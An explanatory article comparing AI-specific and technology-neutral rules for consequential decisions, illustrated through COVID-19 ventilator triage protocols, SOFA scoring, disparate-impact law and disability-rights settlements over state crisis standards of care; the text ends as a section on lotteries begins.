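# Should rules for consequential AI decisions also govern human-written protocols?

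## What is the disagreement about?

Hospitals, employers, lenders and public agencies make many decisions about people by following rules. The rule may be a checklist on paper, a formula in a computer program, or a statistical model that a computer has fitted to past cases. Legislators have begun to write laws that apply only to the computerised kinds. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. In the United States, legislators introduced at least seventy-five bills on artificial intelligence in civil matters between January 2022 and September 2024, according to a survey in *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Forty-four of them expressly targeted biased AI.

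Laws on AI decision-making usually cover consequential decisions, meaning those that materially affect a person's access to health care, work, housing, credit, education or public services. But people also make these decisions using written protocols, which can be inaccurate or unfair too. In a prominent case during the COVID-19 pandemic, officials and hospitals wrote protocols for rationing ventilators, and critics said those protocols had faults that AI laws target.

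### One rule in four forms

Suppose a hospital has more patients in respiratory failure than ventilators. Staff score each patient by how badly the lungs, kidneys, heart and other organs are failing. Patients with lower scores are more likely to survive, so they get ventilators first. The hospital could apply this rule in at least four ways.

1. A printed card. A nurse looks up the patient's oxygen level, finds the matching row and writes down the points, does the same for each organ, and adds up the column by hand. Suppose the total is seven.

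2. A spreadsheet. The nurse types the same measurements into a file, and the file returns seven. Slips in the adding disappear, though slips in the typing do not.

3. An automatic calculation in the patient record. Software takes the latest laboratory results for every patient on the ward, works out the points without anybody asking, and shows a ranked list. The patient still has seven points, unless one of the results is out of date.

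4. A learned model. Engineers feed a program the records of several thousand earlier patients, including which of them died. The program adjusts its internal weights until its predictions fit those records closely, and then gives each new patient a probability of dying: 0.31, say. The points have gone, and nobody chose the weights.

The card is a written protocol because people write the rule and apply it. The calculation in the patient record is an automated formula because people write the rule and a computer carries it out. The spreadsheet falls between the two, since the computer does the arithmetic and the nurse does everything else. A learned model gets its rule from data, and no person writes it out. ONC, the US government's health technology office, similarly defines predictive tools as relying on models that "derive relationships from training data".

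Human-written protocols and data-driven tools overlap a little. When Ranzani, Schenck and colleagues (2025) updated SOFA, the most widely used organ-failure score, they combined rounds of expert opinion with patient data. A nurse can still apply such a score from a card, so it counts as a written protocol even though data helped to set the points. The word "algorithm" can also cover both paper and software. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) defines an algorithm as "an abstract, formalized description of a computational procedure", and the nurse's card fits that definition well enough.

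Who applies the rule and who writes it both change between the card and the learned model. The computer takes over applying the rule from the nurse at around the spreadsheet stage, but people still write the rule until the learned model arrives. Someone who worries about "algorithms" may have either change in mind. An objection to removing the nurse already applies to the automatic calculation, while an objection to a rule without an author applies only to the learned model. An objection to turning a sick person into a number applies even to the card.

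### Technology-neutral and AI-specific rules

A technology-neutral rule applies to a decision or its effects whatever tool the decision-maker uses. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) describes the principle as regulating the use and consequences of a technology instead of the technology itself. An AI-specific rule applies only to decisions that involve AI or automation.

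US health care has an example of the neutral kind. Federal civil-rights regulations forbid hospitals and other recipients of federal health money to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *§ 92.4 Definitions* defines these to include "any automated or non-automated tool" that supports clinical decisions. The health department meant everything "from flowcharts and clinical guidelines to complex computer algorithms", as quoted in the law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. The definition covers all four versions of the ventilator rule. Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, according to the text in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*.

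Colorado has AI-specific rules. The General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. An organisation that uses such technology must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain within thirty days what part the technology played, and it must offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The law excludes calculators, as well as spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. The duties start on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays them.

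The Colorado law would have little effect on the hospital, because organisations under the federal health-privacy law are largely exempt, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It matters more if an employer uses the point score to rank job applicants. An applicant who loses out on a printed card gets no notice, explanation or review under the law, and neither does one who loses out on an ordinary spreadsheet that a manager reads and analyses. The definition's wording appears to cover software that computes the same points and ranks the applicants automatically, and it clearly covers a learned model. Yet the applicants scored by card, spreadsheet and software may have received the same score for the same reasons.

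### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or disability. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification.

Suppose 200 patients need ventilators, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and the hospital offers one to every patient who scores eight points or fewer. If the score counts only organ failure, 60 patients in each group qualify.

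Now the hospital adds a line to the card that gives every member of group B three extra points. That pushes 24 of group B's 60 over the cutoff and leaves 36. A patient from group A with seven points gets a ventilator, and an equally sick patient from group B, who has ten, does not. This is disparate treatment, and anyone who reads the card can see it.

Suppose the extra line instead gives three points to any patient with a chronic illness, whichever group they belong to. Chronic illness is more common in group B, so the line pushes 6 patients from group A and 24 from group B over the cutoff. That leaves 54 in group A and 36 in group B. The line doesn't mention the groups, and perhaps nobody thought about them, but group B ends up with the same 36 ventilators as before. Its success rate is two-thirds of group A's. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a rate below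 80% of the most successful group's is evidence of discrimination.

The gap alone does not decide a case. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The challenger can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have served the same need. In the ventilator example, the hospital would say that chronic illness predicts death. Suppose it does, but counting only severe chronic illness predicts death equally well and excludes just 3 patients from group A and 9 from group B. That leaves 57 and 51, a ratio of 89%. A hospital that kept the broader rule after learning this would struggle to defend it.

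A card's impact depends on both its rule and the patients it is used for. Where chronic illness is equally common in both groups, the same card creates no gap between them, so nobody can certify a card as unbiased once and for all. The legal scholar Pauline Kim makes the same argument about predictive algorithms, in work summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026). She argues that nobody can certify a model as permanently unbiased, because the same model can discriminate in one setting and not in another.

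Disparate treatment is harder to apply to learned models than disparate impact, because it depends largely on reasons and a model comes with no written reasons. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* lists the people whose intent might count: those whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who chose and tested the model, or its users. The question of whose intent counts remains unsettled. Results are much easier to examine, because anyone with the records can count the 54 and the 36. Accordingly, about 82% of the surveyed bills that focus on discrimination call for some kind of testing or auditing of AI systems' outputs.

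The two ideas can also conflict, as they did in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a well-known case that didn't involve AI. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had qualified at roughly twice the rate of Black and Hispanic candidates, and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. A group of mostly white firefighters sued for intentional discrimination, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. A hospital that rewrote its card or retrained its model because it had counted 54 and 36 might face the same argument. Disparate impact has also lost official support since then. In December 2025 the Justice Department dropped it from its rules for recipients of federal funds (Hontos, Sullivan and Gillespie, 2025, *Justice Department Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*).

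### Two claims

The case for AI-specific law usually runs together two claims:

1. Harms from algorithms differ in kind from harms in paper procedures.

2. The law should therefore treat algorithms and paper procedures differently.

Software would differ in kind from a card if it could do a wrong that a card cannot, or one that the remedies for a bad card could not address. Harming more people is only a difference in amount. If a badly designed card turns away ten patients in one hospital, and software with the same flaws turns away a thousand across a hundred hospitals, the harm is a hundred times larger, but each patient has suffered the same wrong for the same reason.

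Several scholars think AI decisions differ from human ones. Nardocci (2026), in *Discrimination Revised*, describes the view that discrimination by AI has traits that human discrimination lacks. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be quantified, which changes the nature of the decision. The Harvard chapter adds that outsiders often cannot see how a model reached its result, and that people have an interest in being able to hold someone responsible for a decision against them.

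These arguments do not all draw the same distinction. Solove and Matsumi's complaint about numbers applies to the printed card almost as much as to the learned model, since the card also leaves out anything about a patient that does not earn points. Their complaint separates scoring from open-ended judgement rather than paper from AI. The argument from opacity fits the learned model much better than the card.

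On the other side, Coglianese and Lai (2022) reply in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* that government already runs on the algorithms implicit in human decision-making, which are arguably more complex and more open to abuse than digital ones. They think the useful question is which kind works better. That is a sensible test for a hospital choosing between the card and the model, but it does not quite answer the first claim, because a model could rank patients better on average and still fail some of them in a way that no card would.

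Even if the first claim is true, the second does not follow. Suppose the learned model goes wrong in some entirely new way and the result is again 54 and 36. A rule that made hospitals compare the two groups' success rates would detect the problem in both the model and the card, whatever the cause. A difference between AI and human-written protocols might also be a reason for lighter duties on AI. Some scholars argue that AI makes human bias easier to detect, and if they are right, the card may need closer monitoring than the model.

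The second claim could also hold without the first. A regulator with a small staff could reasonably start with software, because one program can reach patients in a hundred hospitals. A hospital also depends on the seller to explain a model's limits, but it can read the whole card itself, so requiring sellers to supply documentation makes sense for the model and would add little for the card. The burden of giving notice of every checklist in every workplace might also outweigh the benefit. None of these reasons requires algorithmic harm to be a special kind of harm. Ojanen reaches a related conclusion about the EU's AI Act: departures from neutrality, such as the provisions for general-purpose models, improved the Act's scope and its chances of lasting.

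Treating automated tools and human-written protocols differently can also give people unequal protection, though. A manager who fires an at-will employee in the United States generally owes no explanation. Under a New Jersey bill that the Harvard chapter discusses, an employee whose dismissal resulted from an automated tool could demand a written statement of specific reasons. This difference is a defect if employees need the reasons because they were dismissed, but not if they need them because a tool was used. Schuett (2023), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a legal definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Schuett finds existing definitions of AI highly over-inclusive and vague, and recommends that legislators target specific risks instead. If the risk is an unfair ranking of patients, a law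 that covers only software is under-inclusive whenever the card ranks them just as unfairly.

Someone who rejects the second claim still has to decide how strict the common rule should be. The federal health regulation directs hospitals to examine their paper tools along with their software, which brings new scrutiny to the nurse's card. The *Technology‑Neutral Anti‑Discrimination Clarification Act*, a model bill that the American Legislative Exchange Council drafted for state legislators, is also neutral between tools, but it leaves the learned model under existing civil-rights law. It confirms that discrimination is unlawful whatever the tool, and it would spare some technology developers liability for what others do with their products.

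## How did pandemic triage protocols rank patients?

The ventilator card is a simplified version of plans that many American states and hospitals already had, or hurriedly wrote, when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. These plans, which health officials call crisis standards of care, set out how hospitals ration treatment when demand exceeds supply. Triage here means deciding who is treated first, or at all. Two protocols, from New York State and the University of Pittsburgh, served as models for many others.

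### Who wrote the plans, and when they applied

The New York protocol appears in *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), by the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law, an advisory body of doctors, lawyers, clergy and ethicists. The Task Force was planning for a flu pandemic on the scale of 1918. It published a draft in 2007, held thirteen focus groups around the state, and revised the draft with help from clinical specialists. The guidelines are voluntary, and the Task Force acknowledged that nobody had tested them in a real emergency.

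The Pittsburgh protocol is a model hospital policy that two doctors, Douglas White and Bernard Lo, published in March 2020. *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (White and Lo, 2020) builds on a framework they proposed with two colleagues in 2009. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the policy or were about to, according to Suresh's *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?*, an article from the University of Pittsburgh's medical centre.

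*No protocol and no liability* (Caraccio, White and Jotwani, 2020) listed guidelines for thirty states as of July 2020, though two of those states had not officially adopted theirs. Twenty-six of the thirty used the SOFA organ-failure score, and only five were specific to COVID-19. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic* (Romney, Fox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 state plans and found that only 16 had clear triggers for starting triage and clear lines of responsibility.

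*Scarce Medical Resources Caused by COVID-19 Lead to Difficult Allocation Decisions* (Baker-White and Davis, 2021) describes Idaho's procedure for activating crisis standards, which was one of the clearer ones. When someone asks the state health department to activate the standards, the department determines whether every other option has run out. If so, it convenes a committee of officials and health-care providers, which can recommend activation. Hospitals can then give intensive care beds to the patients most likely to survive, as Fortune (2021) reported when Idaho activated the standards for its northern hospitals in September 2021.

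Few states went that far. The Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2022) lists New Hampshire, Arizona and New Mexico as activating plans in 2020, although Baker-White and Davis count only Arizona and New Mexico. For 2021, the Network lists Idaho, Alaska, Colorado and, again, New Mexico. Its lists total six states over the two years, but activation did not always mean rationing ventilators. Arizona left the decision to each hospital, and Colorado's 2021 order concerned staffing. Alaska's covered 20 health care facilities (Anchorage Daily News, *Crisis standards of care are now active for 20 health care facilities*, 2021).

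These counts probably understate how often hospitals ran short. Valerie Gutmann Koch, a lawyer who helped write the New York guidelines, told a workshop that some leaders were reluctant to trigger crisis standards or even admit that crisis conditions existed (National Academies, *Evolving Crisis Standards of Care and Ongoing Lessons from COVID-19*, 2022). New York Governor Andrew Cuomo said "there's no protocol" when reporters asked about triage, five years after the state had published one. Where no plan was in force, doctors had to improvise. Govind Persad, a law professor at the same workshop, said some of the most troubling stories of bias came from places with no standard at all.

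### The SOFA score

In the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a doctor scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the scores. A total of 0 means all six are working normally, and 24 is the worst possible total.

| Organ system | What the doctor measures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Blood oxygen relative to oxygen breathed in | Over 400 | 300–400 | 200–300 | 100–200 | Under 100 |
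| Blood clotting | Platelets, thousands per microlitre | Over 150 | 100–150 | 50–100 | 20–50 | Under 20 |
| Liver | Bilirubin, mg/dL | Under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | 12 or more |
| Circulation | Blood pressure, and drugs needed to hold it up | Normal | Low | Low drug dose | Medium dose | High dose |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | Under 6 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine, mg/dL | Under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9 | 5 or more |

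Two invented patients illustrate SOFA scoring. Patient A is 35 and has no other illness. A's lungs are failing badly, with an oxygen ratio of 90 (4 points). A also has 90,000 platelets per microlitre (2 points) and a creatinine of 2.5 (2 points), for a SOFA score of 8. Patient B is 82 and has serious heart disease. B has an oxygen ratio of 150 (3 points), slightly low platelets (1 point), low blood pressure (1 point) and mild kidney trouble (1 point), for a score of 6. B's age and heart disease add no points in themselves.

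European intensive care specialists created SOFA in the 1990s to describe how organ failure develops during a patient's stay, not to decide who should get treatment. Researchers later found that patients with higher scores die more often, but they tested this mainly on general intensive care and sepsis patients, not on people whose lungs alone had failed (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020, *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*). The New York Task Force knew of studies from the 2009 flu pandemic that cast doubt on SOFA's predictions for individual patients. It chose SOFA anyway, for use until a better tool was available, because the score was simple and used clinical measurements instead of opinions about quality of life.

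### New York's protocol

A New York doctor starts by checking for conditions that would kill the patient almost immediately even with aggressive treatment. The list includes certain cardiac arrests, irreversible low blood pressure, a brain injury so severe that the patient does not move in response to pain, burns with a predicted survival of 10% or less, and any other condition that is as quickly fatal. Patients with any of these conditions get no ventilator while supplies are short.

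The 2007 draft also excluded patients on kidney dialysis and some patients with advanced cancer. The Task Force dropped these exclusions once it defined survival as surviving the immediate illness, as two of its staff explain in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020). Some other states kept longer exclusion lists that named disabilities, which led to civil-rights complaints.

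Everyone else gets a colour based on SOFA:

- Red, for scores up to 7, has the highest priority.
- Yellow, for scores from 8 to 11, gets ventilators only after every red patient has one.
- Blue, for scores of 12 and over, gets none while supplies are short.

The published chart also has a green group for patients who do not need a ventilator. It prints the red band as "SOFA < 7", which leaves patients who score exactly 7 without a colour, but a footnote elsewhere in the guidelines puts them in the highest group. Wunsch and colleagues assigned these patients to red when they applied the chart to hospital records.

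If there are more red patients than ventilators, the hospital holds a lottery. The only exception is that a child goes ahead of an adult when their chances are otherwise equal. Old age does not count against a patient. The Task Force did not want triage officers to compare scores within a colour, because it considered patients scoring 5 and 6 to have nearly equal chances of survival. It ruled out first come, first served because poorer patients may lack transport or information, and it also refused to give health workers priority.

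New York's protocol gives patients ventilators for a trial period. Doctors recalculate the SOFA score after 48 and 120 hours, and patients must improve to stay on the machine. A patient whose score falls from 6 to 5 by the 48-hour check stays in the red category, which has the highest priority. If the score is still 5 at 120 hours, the patient moves to blue, the lowest priority, because the score has not improved since the 48-hour check. The hospital can then give the ventilator to someone who is waiting. Doctors reassess patients who pass the 120-hour check every 48 hours after that.

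### Pittsburgh's protocol

White and Lo's protocol gives every patient who would normally qualify for intensive care between 1 and 8 points, and patients with lower scores get higher priority. It excludes none of these patients because White and Lo thought people would read a list of exclusions as a list of lives not worth saving.

Patients first receive 1 point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 points for 6 to 8, 3 points for 9 to 11, or 4 points for 12 or more. The triage team then adds 2 points for a major illness that shortens life, such as moderate dementia or moderately severe lung disease, or 4 points for an illness likely to cause death within a year. Patients with totals of 1 to 3 are in the top band, 4 and 5 in the middle band, and 6 to 8 in the lowest. Hospitals can also rank patients by raw total instead of by band. At least twice a day, hospital leaders decide how far down the ranking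 they have enough supply to treat patients.

Age is the tie-breaker, in four groups: 12 to 40, 41 to 60, 61 to 75, and over 75. White and Lo also recommended priority for people vital to the acute care response, possibly as another tie-breaker. A lottery settles any remaining ties. There is no fixed timetable for reassessment, and a patient generally loses the ventilator only if others are waiting and the patient has become substantially worse. B, whose score stays at 5, would probably keep the ventilator.

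### Who applies the rules

In both protocols, the patient's own doctor does not make the triage decision. New York's triage officer or committee never meets the patient and works from data that the doctor supplies. Pittsburgh's triage officer is an experienced physician, joined by a nurse and an administrator if the hospital can spare them. The policy's target for an initial decision is 90 minutes. White and Lo wanted this separation to make decisions more objective and to keep doctors from having to choose between their own patients.

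Patients and families can appeal a triage decision, but not the rule itself. A Pittsburgh patient who is initially refused a ventilator can argue only that the team miscalculated the score or misapplied a tie-breaker, and the team then recalculates the score. A separate committee of at least three people gives a fuller review to decisions to take a ventilator away. The New York Task Force limited individual appeals to procedural errors and recommended that hospitals also review all their decisions periodically.

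### Two patients in opposite order

Suppose patients A and B arrive together and one ventilator is left. Under New York's protocol, B's score of 6 is coded red and A's score of 8 is coded yellow. Red has priority, so B gets the ventilator. A may wait a long time, because the Task Force expected red patients to outnumber ventilators at the peak of a pandemic.

In Pittsburgh, A gets the ventilator because of B's heart disease. A's SOFA score of 8 and B's score of 6 fall in the same range, so each patient gets 2 points. If B has class III heart failure, the second most severe of four classes, B gets 2 more points and drops to the middle priority band, while A stays in the top one. If B has class IV heart failure and is frail, B has 6 points and falls into the lowest band.

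Both protocols produce these results even when the triage officer is unbiased and makes no arithmetic mistakes. Small changes to the patients would alter the results. If A's score were 7, New York would hold a lottery between A and B. If B's heart were healthy, the two would tie at 2 points in Pittsburgh, and A would get priority for being younger.

Wunsch and colleagues tested how often such disagreements would happen with real patients. Using records of 40,439 admissions of ventilated patients to American intensive care units in 2014 and 2015, they worked out which priority group each protocol would have assigned. New York's put 8.9% in the lowest group and Pittsburgh's put 4.3%. Only 655 admissions, or 1.6% of the total, were in the lowest group under both. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.20.

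Of the 3,612 admissions that New York's protocol ranked lowest, 1,434 were in Pittsburgh's highest group. The disagreement follows from the scoring rules. A previously healthy patient with a SOFA score of 13 gets the lowest priority (blue) in New York but falls in Pittsburgh's middle band, with 4 points. A patient with severe dementia and a SOFA score of 6 gets the highest priority (red) in New York but falls in Pittsburgh's lowest-priority band.

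All these patients had been treated, so the researchers could also see who survived. Of those in New York's lowest group, 39% left hospital alive, compared with 56% in Pittsburgh's. New York's protocol was therefore better at identifying patients who would die in hospital, which was its purpose. The study did not follow patients after discharge, so it does not show which protocol is better for somebody who cares about how long people live afterwards.

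When the researchers used the worst readings from the first day instead of the earliest ones, 60% of admissions got a different SOFA score, and New York's lowest group grew from 8.9% to 11.3%. The researchers also had to approximate some diagnoses, and none of the patients had COVID-19. They thought the protocols might agree more often on patients who had only lung problems, but hospitals in a pandemic also have to triage patients with heart attacks and trauma.

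### Lives, life-years and equal chances

The protocols differ mainly because they reflect different values. New York's protocol is meant to save the most lives, and it counts a life as saved if the patient survives the immediate illness. White and Lo called this a "thin conception" of doing the greatest good, and wanted to save the most life-years as well.

Suppose a ventilator would give patient A a 60% chance of surviving and patient B a 70% chance. Giving it to B saves more lives on average, 0.7 compared with 0.6. But if A would live another 45 years and B another 4, giving it to A saves 27 life-years on average, while giving it to B saves 2.8. More accurate medical predictions would not settle whether to maximise lives or life-years.

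Pittsburgh's points are only a rough measure of life-years. They count illnesses and use age only to break ties, so a healthy 82-year-old gets the same points as a healthy 35-year-old with the same SOFA score. The size of the penalties is also a judgement. Moderate dementia adds 2 points, as much as a rise in SOFA from 5 to 9. White and Lo offered their list of illnesses as examples and said there were probably other reasonable ways to assign the points.

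The argument against counting life-years is that estimates of long-term survival can be biased. Han and Koch describe them as vulnerable to personal prejudice and opinions about quality of life. The estimates also penalise people whose illnesses come from poverty or disability. But a protocol that ignores life-years treats a few months and several decades of further life as equal.

A lottery reflects a different value, that everyone has an equal claim to treatment. Using one for all patients would give ventilators to people who will die anyway, and Persad argued at the National Academies workshop that lotteries often fail to prevent harm or to reduce health inequalities. New York therefore uses SOFA first and holds a lottery only among patients it considers about equally likely to survive. Wider score bands give more weight to equality. A single red band from 0 to 7 creates a large lottery,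 while ranking by exact score would leave very little to chance.

The University of Pittsburgh narrowed, then dropped, long-term survival as a triage criterion within about a year. Its April 2020 version (University of Pittsburgh, 2020) counted only illnesses that severely limited life expectancy. *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (University of Pittsburgh, 2021) ignores long-term survival, so a patient expected to live 3 more years ranks equally with one expected to live 30. Patients whom doctors expect to die within a year still get 4 extra points, which lower their priority. The policy also favours a measure of the risk of dying in hospital that is more accurate than SOFA, and subtracts one point for frontline essential workers and another for residents of the most deprived neighbourhoods. The university said it adjusted for neighbourhood because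 ranking by survival alone tends to deny care to poorer patients and people of color, who often arrive sicker.

Suppose patients A and B both have a 40% risk of dying in hospital, and doctors expect B to live for more than a year. Under the 2021 policy, each has 2 points, and A gets the ventilator because A is younger. But if B lives in one of the most deprived neighbourhoods and A does not, B's score drops to 1 point and B gets the ventilator.

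## What did complaints about disability and age find in the protocols?

New York had a short list of excluded conditions and Pittsburgh had none, but several other states had longer lists that named disabilities. In March 2020 disability organisations began filing complaints with the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the part of the US health department that enforces anti-discrimination law in health care. By August they had complained about nearly a dozen states, according to Disability Scoop's *States Pressured To Remove Disability Bias From Medical Care Guidelines* (2020).

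### Alabama and Tennessee

Alabama's rules came from *Criteria for Mechanical Ventilator Triage Following Proclamation of Mass-Casualty Respiratory Emergency* (2010), an annex to the state's emergency plan. Government Technology reported that the State Committee of Public Health approved the criteria in April 2010 and that the health department suggested hospitals use them as a template.

The criteria had three tiers. In the first, which began once the governor declared an emergency, every hospital would stop offering ventilators to patients with any condition on a long list, which included AIDS, class III or IV heart failure, and lung disease that required oxygen at home. If patient B, the 82-year-old who came first in New York, had class III heart failure, B would get no ventilator in Alabama, even before the hospital ran out. A hospital that ran out could move to the second tier and take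 ventilators away from patients with the listed conditions. In the third tier, it could add its own restrictions, which "may include age-based criteria".

The list also described people with "severe or profound mental retardation" (now called intellectual disability) or moderate to severe dementia as "unlikely candidates for ventilator support". The drafters added that doctors should go by a patient's earlier functioning and expected recovery rather than by diagnosis. But they defined functioning to include "social, intellectual, professional" life, so a patient's career could have affected their chance of getting a ventilator.

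The original version of Tennessee's *Guidance for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Resources* (Tennessee Altered Standards of Care Workgroup, 2016) denied hospital admission to people with advanced neuromuscular diseases, such as spinal muscular atrophy, if they needed help with daily activities or needed a ventilator long-term. It also excluded people with metastatic cancer, some people with dementia and some with brain injuries.

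Disability Rights Tennessee (2020) and other organisations complained to OCR on March 27, together with several people who feared that hospitals would turn them or their relatives away. One was Erin Brady Worsham, an artist whom doctors diagnosed with the nerve disease ALS in 1994 and gave three years to live. By 2020 she had outlived that prediction by 23 years. Another was Jean Marie Lawrence, who had muscular dystrophy, used a ventilator for 12 to 20 hours a day and worked 40 hours a week. Two people cannot show how often such prognoses are wrong, but a rule that excludes everyone with a given diagnosis leaves doctors no room for exceptions.

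Neither Alabama nor Tennessee is on the Network for Public Health Law's list of states that activated crisis standards in 2020 or 2021. The complaints were about what hospitals might do under the written rules, not about patients they had already refused.

### What the states agreed to change

OCR responded to the Alabama complaint and others like it with a bulletin on March 28, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*. In it, OCR said that treatment decisions should be based on an individual assessment and objective medical evidence, not on stereotypes or judgments about quality of life.

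Alabama settled on April 8, according to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020). The state had issued new guidelines in February, but the 2010 criteria were still on some of its web pages, and OCR could not tell whether hospitals might still apply them. Alabama agreed to remove links to the criteria, announce that they were not in effect, and keep similar provisions out of future guidelines.

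Settlements with other states followed. Between them, the revised plans changed six things:

| Criterion | Change | States |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by diagnosis | Doctors assess each patient individually | Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Utah |
| Age | No automatic cut-offs | Alabama, Utah |
| Long-term survival | Only short-term survival counts | Tennessee, Utah, Arizona |
| Expected length or intensity of treatment | No longer a reason for lower priority | Tennessee, Utah |
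| Patient's own ventilator | Hospitals should not give it to someone else | Tennessee |
| SOFA points caused by a lasting disability | Doctors can adjust the score | Tennessee, Arizona |

OCR's settlements became more demanding within a few months. In April, Pennsylvania removed language that singled out particular disabilities, but its plan still aimed to save years of life as well as lives. In June, Tennessee had to stop considering long-term life expectancy, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020). Arizona's *COVID-19 Addendum* (2021) counts only survival until hospital discharge.

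OCR objected to "blunt age cutoffs" but accepted that age could be one relevant clinical factor in an individual assessment, as the Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) explains. A doctor may therefore take into account that a patient is 82 when estimating the chance of survival, but a hospital may not refuse everyone over 80.

The rule about personal ventilators protects people who already use one at home. If a hospital treated every ventilator in the building as shared, someone who arrived with a chest infection and their own ventilator could lose it to a patient with a better score. Tennessee's revised guidance prevents this, although doctors still reassess patients on the hospital's own ventilators daily after the first two or three days.

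DREDF, a disability law centre that joined the Tennessee complaint, says in *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020) that no earlier OCR settlement had dealt with personal ventilators or adjustments to scoring tools. On April 22, two weeks after OCR settled with Alabama, the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program (2020) had asked the state's governor to address both.

### How a lasting disability lowers the coma score

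The SOFA score does not mention disability, but it can still count a disability against a patient. Its brain component uses the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of acute brain injury. A doctor rates eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, so a fully alert patient usually scores 15. A lower coma score adds SOFA points, which lowers the patient's priority.

Suppose patient C has cerebral palsy and has never been able to speak. C arrives with COVID-19, fully alert. C's eyes are open (4) and C moves when asked (6), but C says nothing (1). C's coma score is 11, which adds 2 SOFA points. Patient D is just as ill but can talk, so D's coma score is 15 and adds no points.

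If each patient has 6 points from the other five organ systems, D's total is 6 and C's is 8. New York would code D red and C yellow, so D would get a ventilator first. Tennessee's bands give the same result. If each patient has 10 points from the other organs, D is yellow with 10 and C is blue with 12, so C gets no ventilator while supplies are short.

Someone who can neither speak nor move on request fares even worse. With open eyes, their coma score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which adds 3 SOFA points. Alabama's criteria classed any coma score of 8 or less as a severe head injury, but this person may be fully conscious.

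Tennessee's revised guidance describes this problem and allows a "reasonable modification" of SOFA, but does not specify how large it should be. Several disability organisations and the law professor Samuel Bagenstos proposed two methods in *Evaluation Framework for Crisis Standard of Care Plans* (2020). A doctor could ignore points caused by a lasting condition, which would reduce C's score from 8 to 6. Or the hospital could raise the cut-offs for C, so that the top band ran up to 9 instead of 7. Either method would put C in the same group as D.

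Both depend on a doctor knowing what is normal for the patient. C cannot explain that the silence is lifelong, so a relative or carer may have to. Many hospitals barred visitors during the pandemic, and the Tennessee settlement also required exceptions where a disabled patient needed a visitor for equal access to care. The doctor must also decide which lasting conditions make death more likely. The framework would let those conditions count if there were objective medical evidence. That would put some individual judgement back into a score that New York had chosen partly for its simplicity.

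### Frailty scores in England

A similar problem arose in England that March. In its *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (2020) on critical care, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service, asked hospitals to assess every adult for frailty on admission with the Clinical Frailty Scale. Scores run from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill) and depend largely on how much help a person needs with everyday tasks.

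In the flowchart that NICE published with the guideline, patients who scored below 5 and wanted critical care were candidates for it. If a patient scored 5 or more, doctors would first consider the patient's other illnesses and how sick they were, and might then decide that critical care was not appropriate.

Needing help is a useful warning sign in an 80-year-old who managed alone a year ago, but a much weaker one in a healthy 30-year-old with Down's syndrome who has always needed help with shopping, housework and washing. That person could score 6 even with a sound heart and lungs.

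The National Autistic Society emailed Paul Chrisp, the director of NICE's Centre for Guidelines, on March 23 to object to using the scale for "all adults". Others threatened legal action, as Lintern (2020) reported in The Independent. Specialists in the health service's frailty network also revised their advice on the scale, and on March 25 NICE changed the guideline to match. Doctors were no longer to use the scale for younger people or for anyone with a learning disability, autism or a stable long-term disability such as cerebral palsy, and were to assess those patients individually.

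A second amendment on March 31 clarified the recommendation and the flowchart, according to NICE's log of changes. Mencap (2020), a learning disability charity that had raised concerns, said the revised guidance made clear that doctors should never use the scale for these groups.

### Would a lottery be fairer?

The settlements did not resolve how far a hospital may take a disability into account when the disability actually reduces a patient's chances. Two essays published in the Yale Law Journal Forum in May and June 2020 took opposing positions on this question.

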